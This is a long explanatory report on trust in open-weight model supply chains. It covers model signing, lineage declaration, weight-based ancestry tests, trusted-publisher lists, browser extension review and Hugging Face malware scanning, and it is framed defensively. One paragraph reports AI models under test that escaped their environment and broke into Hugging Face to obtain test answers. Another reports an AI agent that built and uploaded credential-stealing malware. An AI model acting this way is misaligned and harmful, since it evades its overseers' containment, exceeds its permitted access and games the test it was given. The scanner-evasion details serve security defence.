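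The user can check from the files alone that nobody has changed them since the volunteer signed them, but has to trust someone's claims about where they came from. CoSAI accepts this, and in its scheme a signature ties a claim to an identity and users decide which identities to believe. They can stop believing a publisher who turns out to have made a false claim.

Other people could check some of these claims by repeating the work. If the volunteer recorded the conversion program, its version and all the settings, someone else could in principle convert the merge again and compare the hashes. They could also repeat the merge itself and compare hashes if they had its complete recipe. Repeating a fine-tune is much harder because it requires the training data and the computing power, and small differences between machines can change the result.

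Most downloads are of models with shorter derivation chains than this one. *Economies of Open Intelligence* attributes 7% of downloads to models with two or more rounds of derivation.

### How reliable self-declared lineage is

Most makers on Hugging Face don't declare a model's parent in the field provided. In *TensorDex*, Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined all 2.75 million model repositories on the site in March 2026 and found usable base-model information in only 25.8%. Even among the most downloaded fifth, 54.3% had none. Few of the repositories without this information can hold base models with nothing to declare, since the researchers classify 99.6% of the site's models as fine-tuned. They also warn that people often copy the information from other repositories or edit it in ways that make it wrong.

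Many makers name the base model in the text of the model card. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) measured how much this helps a program identify the parents of about 2,000 models. The score depended on how high the program ranked the correct parent, with 1 for always ranking it first. A program that used only the recorded connections among items on the hub scored 0.55. Moving the models named in the card to the top of its list raised the score to 0.83.

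A hub could therefore suggest a parent model and ask the maker to confirm it, which would be less risky than filling in the field without asking. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) did not use the text of model cards because many of them mention unrelated models for comparison.

Laufer and colleagues built their family trees from the declared parents, so the trees contain any errors and omissions in those declarations. They also compared licenses across 320,065 pairs of parents and children. About 15% of the pairs had different licenses, and the changes mostly went from restrictive to permissive. For example, the license for Google's Gemma models requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include the agreement, which prohibits certain uses. Children of Gemma models that had a different license most often used Apache 2.0 or MIT,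 which have no such terms.

This license drift continues when developers build models into applications. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that 35.5% of the steps from a model to an application dropped restrictive clauses.

Derived models also have thinner documentation. On average, a derived model's card is about half as long as its parent's, and about 30% of derived models have cards whose wording suggests that software wrote them. Copies of Mozilla's root list similarly lost cutoff dates and other conditions. A warning on a base model's page will probably not reach users of models two generations removed unless software copies it to those models' pages.

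A truthful base-model field can still leave out part of a model's ancestry. Developers often train models on text that other models wrote, or use another model to judge the answers. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) call this "hidden heritage", find that developers rarely disclose it in any standard form, and propose a safety card with fields for it. They also found almost no relationship between the popularity of the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face and how much their cards said about safety, so user demand is unlikely to solve the problem.

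### Inferring ancestry from the model itself

If a maker doesn't name the parent model or lies about it, researchers can look for evidence in the weights. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, so they stay far closer to the parent's than to those of a separately trained model.

*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) turned this into a tool. One of its measures is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of weights have the same proportions and close to 0 when they are unrelated. A quantized copy of Mistral's base model scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. The tool takes about two minutes and reads 100 to 300 megabytes of a model that might take up 15 gigabytes. It combines four such measures into a probability, reports a match only at 90% or above, and labels results between 50% and 90% inconclusive.

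In a test on 13 models with well-documented parents, the tool identified the right parent every time. It also reported no matches among 107 pairs of unrelated models. These results are encouraging, but the sample is small. By a standard rule of thumb, after zero errors in 107 trials, the true error rate could still be almost 3%. If Hugging Face ran one comparison on each of its roughly 2,500 new models a day, it could wrongly accuse up to 70 makers daily.

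The tool can also check the recipe of a merge. For each layer, a merged model's weights *y* are roughly a weighted average of its parents' weights:

*y* ≈ *a*₁*x*₁ + *a*₂*x*₂, where *a*₁ + *a*₂ = 1

The parents are usually fine-tunes of the same base, so *x*₁ and *x*₂ are nearly identical and a direct calculation of the shares produces noise. Subtracting one parent from everything fixes this:

*y* − *x*₁ ≈ *a*₂(*x*₂ − *x*₁)

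Now the calculation uses only the differences between the fine-tunes, which are distinctive. For NeuralPipe, the tool estimated overall shares of 64% and 36%. Its layer-by-layer estimates closely followed the maker's published recipe, with correlations of 0.999 for one type of layer and 0.970 for the other, so nobody has to take the maker's claim on trust in this case. But the tool needs a list of possible parents, and if the true ones are missing, the shares it reports can be misleading.

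Other tests compare two models' outputs instead of their weights, so they also work on models available only through a company's service. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) tested this on more than 600 models. It found 80 to 90% of the parent-child relationships that existed, and 90 to 95% of those it reported were real. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) extends the approach to several ancestors at once. These tests used models with at most 4 billion parameters, while gpt-oss-120b has roughly 30 times as many.

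Ancestry tests can fail for several reasons. Distillation, in which a new model is trained on another model's answers, leaves no shared weights for a test to detect. Adding layers can also hide the connection. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool found no match for SOLAR-10.7B, whose makers had expanded a 32-layer model to 48 layers. Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can rearrange its weights without changing how it behaves, and researchers have defeated fingerprints that others had considered robust.

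A developer could instead plant a watermark in the weights before release, but Casper and colleagues note that ordinary changes such as fine-tuning and quantization can make current watermarks undetectable. They add that mapping a whole hub with existing methods would take millions of comparisons.

False accusations can do damage. In July 2025, an anonymous group claimed that Huawei had derived its Pangu Pro model from Alibaba's Qwen. The group had found a correlation of 0.927 between patterns in the two models' weights, whereas unrelated models typically score between 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei denied the claim, the analysis went offline, and no neutral party could repeat it. Bin Adil and Aamir therefore publish their data so that anyone can repeat a test, and they describe a match only as "statistically consistent" with derivation. Their tool reports a contradiction only if the maker has named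 a parent model and the weights are strong evidence against that claim.

This caution is sensible, but it gives makers a reason to leave the field blank, because a blank field can't be proven false. A trusted-publisher list could fix that by requiring makers to fill it in.

### Designing a trusted-publisher list

Unlike a CA, a model publisher vouches only for its own releases. If it fails, the harm is limited to people who use those releases or models derived from them. Admission requirements can therefore be much lighter than Mozilla's, with no annual audit.

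The login services behind Sigstore are more like CAs, since anyone who can fake a login can sign as someone else. Software that checks signatures needs a short, strict list of login services and a longer list of publishers.

**Who admits publishers.** CoSAI would let each user decide whom to trust. A bank could do that, but most users would copy someone else's list, as most operating systems copied Mozilla's. A large hub is the obvious candidate to maintain the list because it already manages publishers' accounts and controls its own search results. But it may have a conflict of interest. If NVIDIA completes its purchase of Hugging Face, it would be judging competitors whose models it hosts, much as Google judges CAs that compete with its own. The hub should publish its decisions and reasons, and let runtimes and companies use a different list. It should also make any conditions it places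 on publishers machine-readable, so that they are less likely to be lost when the list is copied.

An applicant could show control of its account by signing a test release. After that, it would have to sign every release in full, log the signature, and name each parent model or state that there is none. The record should contain the parent's hash as well as its name, since the files behind a name can change. The hub could check these records with an ancestry test, but a person should review any mismatch before the hub acts on it.

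**Which sanctions apply.** The browser makers' sanctions translate fairly well:

| Problem | Response | Browser precedent |
|---|---|---|
| An honest mistake in a lineage record | A correction and a public report | CA incident reports |
| Repeated mistakes and broken promises | No trust in releases logged after a cutoff date | Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock |
| A stolen account | No trust in releases logged during the theft | The block on eMudhra's weak keys |
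| A deliberate backdoor | Removal from the list and a block on the affected files | DigiNotar |

Unlike a website's certificate, a model's signature can remain valid indefinitely, and people may use the model for years. In addition to the cutoff date, the list would therefore need a second, later date after which the older releases also lose their status. Blocking a file by its hash catches only exact copies, so the block would miss a quantized version of the model, which has a new hash.

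What happens to derivative models should depend on why the parent model's publisher lost its standing. If the publisher was careless with its records, there is little reason to penalize people who built on its models. Automatic penalties could also do great damage in a model family as large as Qwen's.

If someone stole the publisher's account and replaced a model, the hashes in the lineage records, but not names alone, would show which derivatives came from the genuine files and which came from the replacement.

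A backdoor in the parent model is the most serious case, because fine-tunes and quantized copies may inherit it. The hub should warn users of every known descendant until someone has tested that descendant or rebuilt it from a clean parent. Makers declare parents for only about a quarter of models, so the hub would have to use ancestry tests to find the other descendants. A false match would put a temporary warning on a maker's model, which is easier to justify than accusing the maker of lying.

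### When users mistake identity for safety

Users may take a badge that confirms who published a model as a sign that the model is safe. Misleading badges in browser extension stores suggest this is a real danger, and some descriptions of model signing encourage the mistake. OpenSSF introduces the Kaggle prototype by asking how hubs could ensure that their models are "authentic and safe", although a signature addresses only authenticity. In NVIDIA's catalog, the page for Meta's Llama 3.1 has a "Signed" badge. Users check the signature with NVIDIA's certificate, so it shows that NVIDIA published those files, but a visitor could easily assume that Meta had signed them.

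A well-known publisher doesn't guarantee complete license documents. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) checked whether models and datasets with permissive licenses included the license text and copyright notice that those licenses require. Only 3.2% of models had both, as did 1.5% of models and datasets from major organizations.

A hub could reduce the confusion by replacing "Verified" with a specific statement, such as "Published by Mistral AI; files unchanged". Better still, it could do as browsers do and mainly alert people when a check fails. Safety results should have a separate label that names the tester and the exact version tested. CoSAI's scheme allows this because outsiders can sign claims about someone else's model. A safety result shouldn't carry over to a fine-tune, which may behave differently.

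### Anonymous hobbyists

Hobbyists do much of the work on open-weight models, and some of them want to stay anonymous. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) studied r/LocalLLaMA, a large online forum for people who run and customize models on their own machines. Members valued privacy, local control and independence from platforms that might change without warning. Many would presumably dislike having to show a passport to a hub owned by a large company.

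Developers can sign models under a pseudonym, and the OpenSSF standard accepts a key that a hobbyist creates at home. If the same key signs ten good models over two years, users have some reason to trust the eleventh. Sigstore's public log records the signer's identity, so it is less suitable for someone who signs in with a personal email address. Using a pseudonymous hub account instead would avoid that.

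Pseudonyms weaken the sanctions, since a publisher who loses one can start again under another. A hub could require a track record before it lists a pseudonymous publisher, so that anyone who changed names would have to build a new record. Newcomers would be less visible, even if the hub still let everyone upload and download. CoSAI presents a larger market share for trusted publishers as a benefit of signing, and that share would come from unlisted publishers. Putting newcomers at this disadvantage seems reasonable if a track record is enough to get listed, but not if the hub lists only companies.

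None of this would stop third-party harm. Someone who wants a model with its safeguards removed can also use signatures to help confirm that the file comes from the person known for making it.

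## Reviewing browser extensions and their updates

A browser extension can read the pages a user opens and change what appears on them. A malicious one can steal a bank password even when the bank's certificate is valid and the extension's publisher is well known. Browser makers try to prevent this by reviewing extensions before offering them in their stores and by disabling installed copies that turn out to be harmful.

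Extension stores have far more to review than root programs do. *Two Heads are Better Than One*, by Chaudhry, Dalla Valle and Fass, reports that in December 2025 there were nearly 200,000 active extensions in Chrome's store, fewer than 57,000 in Firefox's and fewer than 28,000 in Edge's. Software therefore does much of the checking, and human reviewers concentrate on what looks risky.

### From upload to installed copy

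A Chrome extension developer registers an account and uploads a package containing the extension's code and a manifest, a file that lists the requested permissions, such as access to cookies or to every website the user visits. After attackers replaced popular extensions such as MEGA with malicious versions, Google announced that developers would need two-step verification from 2019. Since August 2026, a publisher can have only two extensions in the store by default, according to *Chrome Web Store updates* (Bay, 2026). Publishers who already had more can keep them, and anyone can ask for a higher limit.

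Google reviews updates to Chrome extensions as well as new extensions. Its *Chrome Web Store review process* describes a mix of automated and manual checks. A reviewer may look more closely at a new developer, a new extension, a dangerous permission request or a large change to the code. Most reviews take a few days, but some take weeks. Developers may compress their code but may not scramble it to hide what it does. When Google introduced this ban, over 70% of the malicious and rule-breaking extensions it blocked contained scrambled code.

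Google also rechecks published extensions periodically and when users report a problem. What happens next depends on what it finds:

| Finding | In the store | On users' machines |
|---|---|---|
| Minor violation | The extension stays, and the developer typically gets 7 to 30 days to fix it | Nothing changes during that time |
| More serious violation | Google removes the extension immediately | Chrome disables it after several weeks without a fix, but users can turn it back on |
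| Malware or another extreme violation | Google removes the extension without telling the developer | Chrome disables it, and users can't turn it back on |

Mozilla relies more on checks after publication. It first runs an automated check, and its *Signing and distributing your add-on* says that signing and publication can take up to 24 hours, or longer if Mozilla selects the add-on for manual review. A person can also review the code at any later time.

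This signature comes from the organization that checks the add-on, unlike model signatures that publishers make themselves. Firefox checks for it even on add-ons from other websites, according to Mozilla's *Add-on signing in Firefox*, so Mozilla can enforce its rules outside its own store. But the signature may mean only that the add-on passed an automated check.

If Mozilla later finds a serious risk, it can block the add-on. Firefox then disables it, and Mozilla gives users no way to override the block. Lesser violations can lead to a milder restriction. In a February 2026 case, discussed in *Awaiting review. 7 days until disabling of signed released versions* (2026), Firefox disabled an extension but let users turn it back on after a warning.

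Reviewing every update can delay urgent repairs. Monthly registrations of Chrome extension developers more than doubled in a year, and *What's new in web extensions* (Mihajlija, 2026) links the rise to AI coding tools. In April 2026, Benz apologized on Google's behalf for long waits after a surge in submissions (*PSA*, 2026). Some developers in the discussion reported waiting three weeks or more. The maker of an extension with 600,000 users had been waiting a week for Google to approve a fix for a serious bug.

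Several developers wanted Google to review established extensions first. That would get fixes to more people sooner, but attackers also want extensions with many users, and updates to a hijacked one would be reviewed sooner too. Another developer asked to see each submission's place in the queue. Google's Oliver Dunk replied that this could tell bad actors how long reviewers were looking at their extension. By August, Bay reported that review times were back to expected levels.

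### Why Manifest V3 bans remotely hosted code

Manifest V3 is the current version of Chrome's extension system. Under its predecessor, Manifest V2, an extension could pass review and then download more code from the developer's server. The developer could change that code without submitting an update, so the extension might do things that no reviewer had seen.

Google's *Manifest V3* bans remotely hosted code so that an extension can run only code from its own package, which reviewers can inspect. Microsoft has the same rule for Edge and warns that people could exploit remote code after installation.

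Under Google's *Additional Requirements for Manifest V3*, a reviewer must be able to easily work out everything an extension does from its submitted code. The extension may download images, a user's saved settings, or a file that turns on a feature already in the package, but it may not download instructions, even as data for a built-in interpreter to run. Google allows exceptions for two documented interfaces, one for debugging and one for user scripts. Google may reject or remove an extension if reviewers can't determine what it does.

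The ban took years to reach every extension. Chrome's store stopped accepting new public Manifest V2 extensions in January 2022, but Google's *Manifest V2 support timeline* shows that some users could still run old ones until July 2025, and companies could do so for slightly longer. Google removed the last Manifest V2 extensions from the store on August 31, 2026.

### The dispute over ad blockers

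About 31.5% of internet users have an ad blocker, and many of them know Manifest V3 mainly for a different change. Manifest V2 let an ad blocker inspect each request a page made and cancel those for ads or trackers. Under Manifest V3, the ad blocker gives Chrome a list of rules in advance, and Chrome does the blocking.

Google argues that the old method reduced privacy and speed by routing all of a user's web traffic through the extension. Makers of ad blockers replied that fixed rules adapt less well to new kinds of ads. They also objected to limits on the number of rules and to Chrome's suspension of an extension's background process. Many critics doubted Google's motives because it earns money from advertising. Google later raised the rule limits after consulting the developers.

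Researchers at Goethe University Frankfurt tested the effect in *Privacy vs. Profit* (2025). They ran the old and new versions of Adblock Plus, AdGuard, Stands and uBlock Origin on 114 websites with ads, in ten rounds, and then tried two more samples of websites. The new versions showed no statistically significant loss in blocking ads or trackers. The new version of Stands blocked about six more trackers than the old one, or roughly 30% more. The new versions did leave more empty spaces where ads had been.

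These results are strong evidence against the prediction that Manifest V3 would cripple ad blocking. But the experiment only measured blocking on a sample of websites, so users may have lost something it didn't measure. The full uBlock Origin disappeared from Chrome's store in August 2026, and CyberInsider reports that its replacement, uBlock Origin Lite, has fewer capabilities. Firefox still supports the full version, and the browser Brave hosts its own copy.

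The security case for this change is also weaker than the case for banning remote code. Google withdrew only the version of the interface that can block requests, so an extension with the right permissions can still watch them, which is enough for spyware. Google put both changes into one package, which made it easier for critics to dismiss all of it as self-interest. A model hub with a commercial stake in its own rules could have the same problem.

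### How long harmful extensions stay in the stores

Hsu, Tran and Fass (2024), in *What is in the Chrome Web Store?*, used ChromeStats, a daily archive of the store's contents, to find 10,426 extensions that Google removed for malware and 15,404 that it removed for breaking other rules between July 2020 and May 2023. They also included 184 extensions with known security flaws. The user counts of all these extensions add up to about 346 million, including 280 million for those with malware. The number of people is probably smaller, because someone with three of the extensions is counted three times.

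Malicious extensions stayed in the store for an average of 380 days after their last update. Hsu and colleagues treat this as a minimum, since the malware may have arrived in an earlier update. But the figure could be too high for extensions that downloaded code, since these could turn malicious long after their last update. TeleApp stayed the longest, at eight and a half years.

Well-meaning developers also left vulnerabilities unfixed. Half of the extensions that researchers had found to be vulnerable in 2021 were still in the store two years later with the same flaws.

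Removing an extension from one store doesn't remove it from another. Chaudhry and colleagues examined 6,000 pairs of matching extensions in Chrome's and Edge's stores between June 2022 and March 2025. They found 28 pairs in which Google had removed the extension for malware but Microsoft still offered nearly identical code. They inspected these pairs by hand and confirmed malicious behavior in 13 of the Edge extensions.

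Eleven of the thirteen were still available at the end of the study, with almost 134,000 users in total. They had stayed in Edge's store for an average of 551 days after Google removed the Chrome versions. One, a screen recorder advertised to "privacy-conscious users", sent users' Facebook cookies to an outside server every two days. Its developer updated it twice on Edge after Google removed it from Chrome's store.

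The real number is probably higher. ChromeStats matches extensions by details such as names and descriptions, and developers of malicious extensions are more likely to use different names in different stores.

Difficulty confirming malware doesn't seem to explain the delay. When the researchers reported seven of the extensions to Microsoft on December 16, 2025, the company confirmed and removed five within a day. Google publishes some of its reasons for removing extensions, so Microsoft could have used them as a warning. Edge and Firefox publish none, which makes it harder for Google to learn from their removals. Operating systems that copied Mozilla's root list had similar delays, even though they had far fewer items to track.

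### Approved extensions that turn bad

An extension may be harmless when a reviewer approves it and become harmful later. Browsers install updates automatically, so whoever controls the publisher's account can send new code to every user. A downloaded model is safer in this respect because it doesn't update itself.

On December 24, 2024, an employee of Cyberhaven, a company that helps businesses prevent data leaks, fell for a phishing email, and attackers used the stolen account to take control of the company's Chrome extension. According to DomainTools' *Cyberhaven Breach Likely Part of a Long-Term Criminal Campaign* (2025), the attackers got a developer to authorize a malicious third-party application. Two-step verification may not stop this kind of attack, because a developer who has already logged in grants the access.

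The attackers published a new version that could expose passwords and the tokens that keep users logged in. It was active for just over 25 hours, according to the times in TechRadar's *Google Chrome extensions targeted by hackers to steal user passwords*, and only browsers that updated during that period received it. Google says it reviews all submissions, so this one presumably passed. Cyberhaven's own security team discovered it, and SC Media UK's *Phishing Attack Allowed Malicious Chrome Extension to be Published* reports that it was gone within an hour of detection. Attackers hit other extensions too, and the affected extensions had more than 400,000 users combined, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hackers compromise Chrome extensions with 400,000+ users* (2024).

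The Hacker News (2025) described an investigation by the security company Koi Security into extensions that a group known as ShadyPanda had published over seven years. Five of them, with about 300,000 installations, received a malicious update in mid-2024. Three had operated legitimately for years before that. The updated extensions checked a server every hour for new code to run and recorded every website visit. They switched to harmless behavior if someone opened the browser's developer tools, as a reviewer might well do.

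Another five extensions, in Edge's store, recorded users' page visits, searches and mouse clicks. They account for about 4 million of the campaign's 4.3 million installations, so most of that total doesn't come from the five extensions that changed in 2024. The attackers may have inflated the installation counts. The largest extension, WeTab, was still available when The Hacker News published its report.

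Google reviews updates to extensions and rechecks published ones, so Koi Security's conclusion that stores don't watch extensions after reviewing them on submission is too sweeping. But Google's checks didn't stop the malicious updates in 2024.

The developer of QuickLens, an extension that let people search the contents of their screen with Google Lens, offered it for sale in October 2025, two days after publishing it. It sold, and on February 1, 2026, its store page showed a new owner. On February 17, its roughly 7,000 users began to receive a malicious update. The search feature still worked, but the update removed security protections from the websites users visited and requested new scripts from a server every five minutes.

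QuickLens appeared more than three years after Chrome's store stopped accepting new Manifest V2 extensions, so the ban on remote code must have applied to it. John Tuckner of Annex Security told The Hacker News that the malicious code "never appears in the extension's source files". A reviewer would have seen a function that created images. The extension used that function to run scripts it downloaded later. Reviewers can require developers to submit all their code, but they still have to recognize code that can load more.

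The extension changed owners 16 days before the attack, which was a warning sign for Google. Google's published examples of what prompts a closer review include new developers but not sales. A store could treat the first update after a sale as a new extension and hold it until a person has compared it with the previous version. This wouldn't have helped Cyberhaven, whose extension kept the same registered owner.

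### Badges and ratings

QuickLens had held Chrome's Featured badge, according to TechRepublic's *Chrome Extension Hijacked to Deliver Malware, Steal Crypto Wallets*. Clean Master, one of ShadyPanda's extensions, had held it too. Chrome staff evaluated each extension by hand before giving it the badge, according to Google's *Find great extensions with new Chrome Web Store badges*. But they evaluated one version under one owner, and users had no reason to suspect that either might change.

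Google rechecked badges after granting them. In *Featured Badge Removed. Can't understand why*, Dewde (2025) asked why an unchanged extension had lost its badge. Dunk replied that Google reviews extensions periodically and generally doesn't share specific reasons. An attack can happen between periodic reviews, and the attack through the malicious Cyberhaven update took only a day.

In August 2026, Google announced that it would end the badge later in the year. Bay explained that higher standards across the store had made the badge less meaningful, and encouraged developers to treat user ratings as the strongest signal of quality. Ratings are a poor guide to security, though they may work for quality in general. Among extensions with ratings, Hsu and colleagues found a median of 4.997 out of 5 for those with malware and 5 for those with no known problems. Google will now give more weight to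 recent reviews, which could help if an extension visibly gets worse after a sale, but users may not notice an extension stealing their passwords in the background.

### What each control caught and missed

**Review before publication** probably catches more than is publicly known, because Google doesn't report most rejections. The known failures include GhostPoster, a group of 17 malicious extensions that got into the Chrome, Firefox and Edge stores with code hidden inside image files. The extensions had more than 840,000 installations, and some had been active since 2020, according to ThaiCERT's *17 Malicious Browser Extensions Discovered, Over 840,000 Installations Linked to Data-Stealing Malware* (2026).

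**Permissions** help reviewers decide where to look. In the study by Hsu and colleagues, malicious extensions requested a median of four browser functions, compared with one for extensions with no known problems. But many of the malicious extensions avoided requesting access to all websites, perhaps because that leads to a closer review, and listed large numbers of Google addresses instead. Reviewers also can't use permissions to tell a useful tool from spyware that needs the same access.

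**The ban on remote code** gives Google clear grounds to reject an extension that openly runs scripts from a server. The ban did not stop QuickLens, which disguised what its code was doing.

**Checks after publication** do find malicious extensions. Chaudhry and colleagues counted 6,382 that Google had labeled as malware when it removed them from Chrome's store. But Google seems to have missed easy chances to find more. Nine screenshot extensions shared the same background code, and in early 2023 Google removed three of them for breaking its rules, on dates up to two months apart. A search for copies of that code after the first removal would have flagged the other eight.

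**Limits on publishers** might also have helped. One developer had 1,041 extensions removed for malware and still had 434 in the store in May 2023. Google's new default limit of two extensions per account makes it harder for a developer to publish that many, unless they use many accounts.

**Remote disabling** stops a known malicious extension from running, even if its user does nothing. It can't recover stolen passwords, and it depends on someone finding the problem first. Removal from the store isn't always permanent. Chaudhry and colleagues identified 104 extensions that returned to Chrome's store after being removed for malware. Three Urban VPN extensions also returned in early 2026, after their developer uploaded harmless versions. Google had removed them for collecting people's conversations with AI chatbots.

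## Reviewing uploads on model hubs

When Google reviews a browser extension, it checks the same code for attacks on users and for other policy violations. A model hub needs a separate check for each. Looking for files that attack the person who downloads them is much like scanning for viruses, because the attack is code somewhere in the upload. The hub also has to judge whether someone made a model to harm other people. No reviewer can read that purpose in the billions of numbers that make up a model's weights, so the hub has to rely on the uploader's description or test what the model does.

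### How loading a model can run an attacker's code

A model saved in the pickle format can run code on the computer that loads it, though most users probably think of a model as data. Pickle is a format for saving objects in the programming language Python, and PyTorch, a widely used AI library, uses it by default for weights. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains that a pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the saved object, which the user's computer carries out in order as it loads the file. Some instructions import functions from Python's libraries and run them. An attacker can add instructions that run other code, and the model may still load normally, so the victim notices nothing.

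Hugging Face developed a simpler format, safetensors, to avoid this danger, but attackers have other methods. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* warns that models made with Keras, another AI library, can carry code too. Some models also come with their own Python files, which run if the user has turned on an option to allow them.

In November 2026, an AI agent used that option to spread a program that steals passwords and keys, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). The agent first tested the program on its own machine, which published the agent's own keys. Five hours later, the same account uploaded a model with no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories involved that day. JFrog, a security company that investigated, found no sign that the program had sent back data from a real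 victim.

An attacker may not need to alter a model's files to spread malware. In May 2026, someone copied the page of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model almost word for word and added a script that installed data-stealing software on Windows. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the fake was among the hub's top trending repositories and had over 200,000 downloads when Hugging Face removed it. Fewer people will have been infected, because users had to run the script. A label naming the real publisher might have exposed the fake without a scan.

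### What Hugging Face's scanners check

Hugging Face scans every file each time someone changes a repository, according to its *Malware Scanning*. It uses ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program, which catches many dangerous files but not pickle attacks. For those, another scanner reads a pickle file's instructions without running them, lists the functions the file would import, and highlights suspicious ones.

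Outside companies help Hugging Face review uploads. The hub shows results from JFrog's scanner. Protect AI, a security company, began its partnership with Hugging Face in October 2024, according to its *4M Models Scanned*. VirusTotal (2025), a malware-analysis service, also describes a collaboration with the hub.

If the antivirus scanner flags a file, Hugging Face warns visitors and advises the repository's owner to delete it. Its documentation doesn't describe any automatic block, and it makes users responsible for deciding whether a file is safe. A file may have no scan result, because a scan can take a few minutes or fail. Chrome's store, by contrast, doesn't offer an extension until Google has reviewed it.

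Researchers have found several ways past the pickle scanner. The scanner checks files against a list of dangerous functions, but Checkmarx found unlisted functions that could also run code, according to the security company ReversingLabs. ReversingLabs itself found malicious models in damaged pickle files, which the scanner couldn't process properly. A computer carries out a pickle file's instructions in order, so it may run the malicious ones before it reaches the damage. JFrog's *Unveiling 3 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in PickleScan* reports three more flaws that would let an attacker evade detection.

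Hugging Face's documentation proposes a list of permitted functions, which would be safer than a list of forbidden ones because any unlisted function would trigger a warning. But it would probably also trigger more warnings about harmless files.

### Why most warnings can be wrong

Suppose a hub has 3 million models and 0.1% of them are malicious. Its scanner catches 99% of the malicious models and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. These numbers are illustrative.

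| | Models | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 3,000 | 2,970 |
| Harmless | 2,997,000 | 29,970 |
| Total | 3,000,000 | 32,940 |

Only about 9% of the flags are correct. Catching every malicious model would barely raise that share, because nearly all the errors are false alarms on the huge number of harmless models. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise the share to about half.

Real scanners flag models at a similar rate. The Next Web (2026) reports that Protect AI had examined more than four million models and found about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious issues" in 51,700 of them, about 1.3% of the total. The true share may be higher, since Hugging Face has fewer than four million public model repositories and the total probably includes several versions of some models. These figures also don't measure how many of the flags were correct. Hugging Face says that code inside model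 weights is not always malicious, and JFrog built its scanner to reduce false alarms.

Malicious models may also be much rarer than in the example. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a security researcher scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on November 26, 2026, and found five malicious ones. The scan could find only attacks it recognized, and Hugging Face had already disabled other malicious models. But if there were only five, a scanner with a 1% false-alarm rate would raise about 6,500 false alarms for every malicious model on the hub.

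The five models had 2,428 downloads. In the largest campaign, an account offered two "uncensored" models with a hidden Windows program that gives an attacker remote control of the user's computer. So people who want models without safeguards have as much reason as anyone to want their files scanned.

False alarms are easier to manage if the hub doesn't check everything at once. Hugging Face gains about 2,500 models a day, and the scanner in the example would flag about 27 of them, two or three correctly. A small team could review those by hand, though changes to existing models would add to the work. For older models, the team could start with the 1.5% that account for almost all downloads, which would produce roughly 500 flags. It should also check any repository that suddenly starts trending, or it would catch a fake like the one in May too late.

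### An intrusion through dataset processing

Software that automatically opens strangers' files is itself a target. In July 2026, an intruder got into Hugging Face's internal systems by uploading a malicious dataset. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the dataset exploited two flaws in the software that processes uploads, which let the intruder run code on one of the company's machines. The intruder collected login credentials there, used them to move through several internal systems over a weekend, and reached some internal datasets. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models.

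The intruder turned out to be a group of AI models that OpenAI was testing. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) dates the attack to July 9–13 and OpenAI's admission to July 21. OpenAI had reduced the models' tendency to refuse requests to measure their hacking ability, according to SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*. The models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to get the test answers.

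The flaws were in dataset processing, but a malware scanner that opens uploads faces a similar risk. A hub should run its review software on isolated machines that hold no credentials for other systems and can't change published models. This matters even more if the hub also signs models for publishers.

### What Hugging Face's rules forbid

Virus scanners don't help reviewers judge what a model is for. Hugging Face's content policy bans content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that attempts to generate malicious code. ConductAtlas, a service that archives platforms' terms, quotes both rules in *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*. The policy also bans sexual content involving minors and sexual content "created without explicit consent", according to ConductAtlas' *Restricted Content Categories Including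 Minor Safety and Privacy*.

The word "designed" makes the hacking rule hard to apply. A model that answers every question can help a criminal write malware, but its maker may have had no such purpose. A broader clause requires uploaders to minimize the risk that their content "could be used" to generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* lists this as a rule for Australian users. Reviewers can check what a model could be used for by testing it, whereas the hacking rule requires them to infer its maker's purpose.

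Hugging Face relies heavily on reports from users. Reporting a repository opens a public discussion, according to Hugging Face's *Moderation*. This lets the owner answer and lets outsiders see the complaint, but it could deter a victim who doesn't want to draw attention to a model of herself. The company can then choose from a range of responses, which ConductAtlas' *Account Suspension and Termination Authority* quotes from the policy:

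- ask the uploader to change the content
- lower its ranking
- add a tag saying that it isn't suitable for all audiences
- restrict how people can interact with it
- remove it or disable access
- suspend or close the account

An uploader can contest a decision by email or take it to a certified dispute settlement body. The uploader can also answer a copyright complaint with a counter-notice, and the person who complained then has 14 US business days to take legal action. ConductAtlas notes that the policy sets no notice period for suspensions and no deadline for resolving appeals.

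For models that users flag as high-risk, Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* also describes asking the owner to turn on gating, which makes people request access before they can download the model. By default, everyone who shares their contact details gets access automatically, according to Hugging Face's *Gated models*, but the owner can choose to approve each request by hand. Automatic approval leaves a record of who downloaded the model, provided they gave their real details. Manual approval keeps out only the people the owner rejects, and an owner who made a model for criminals has no reason to reject them.

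### Models without safeguards

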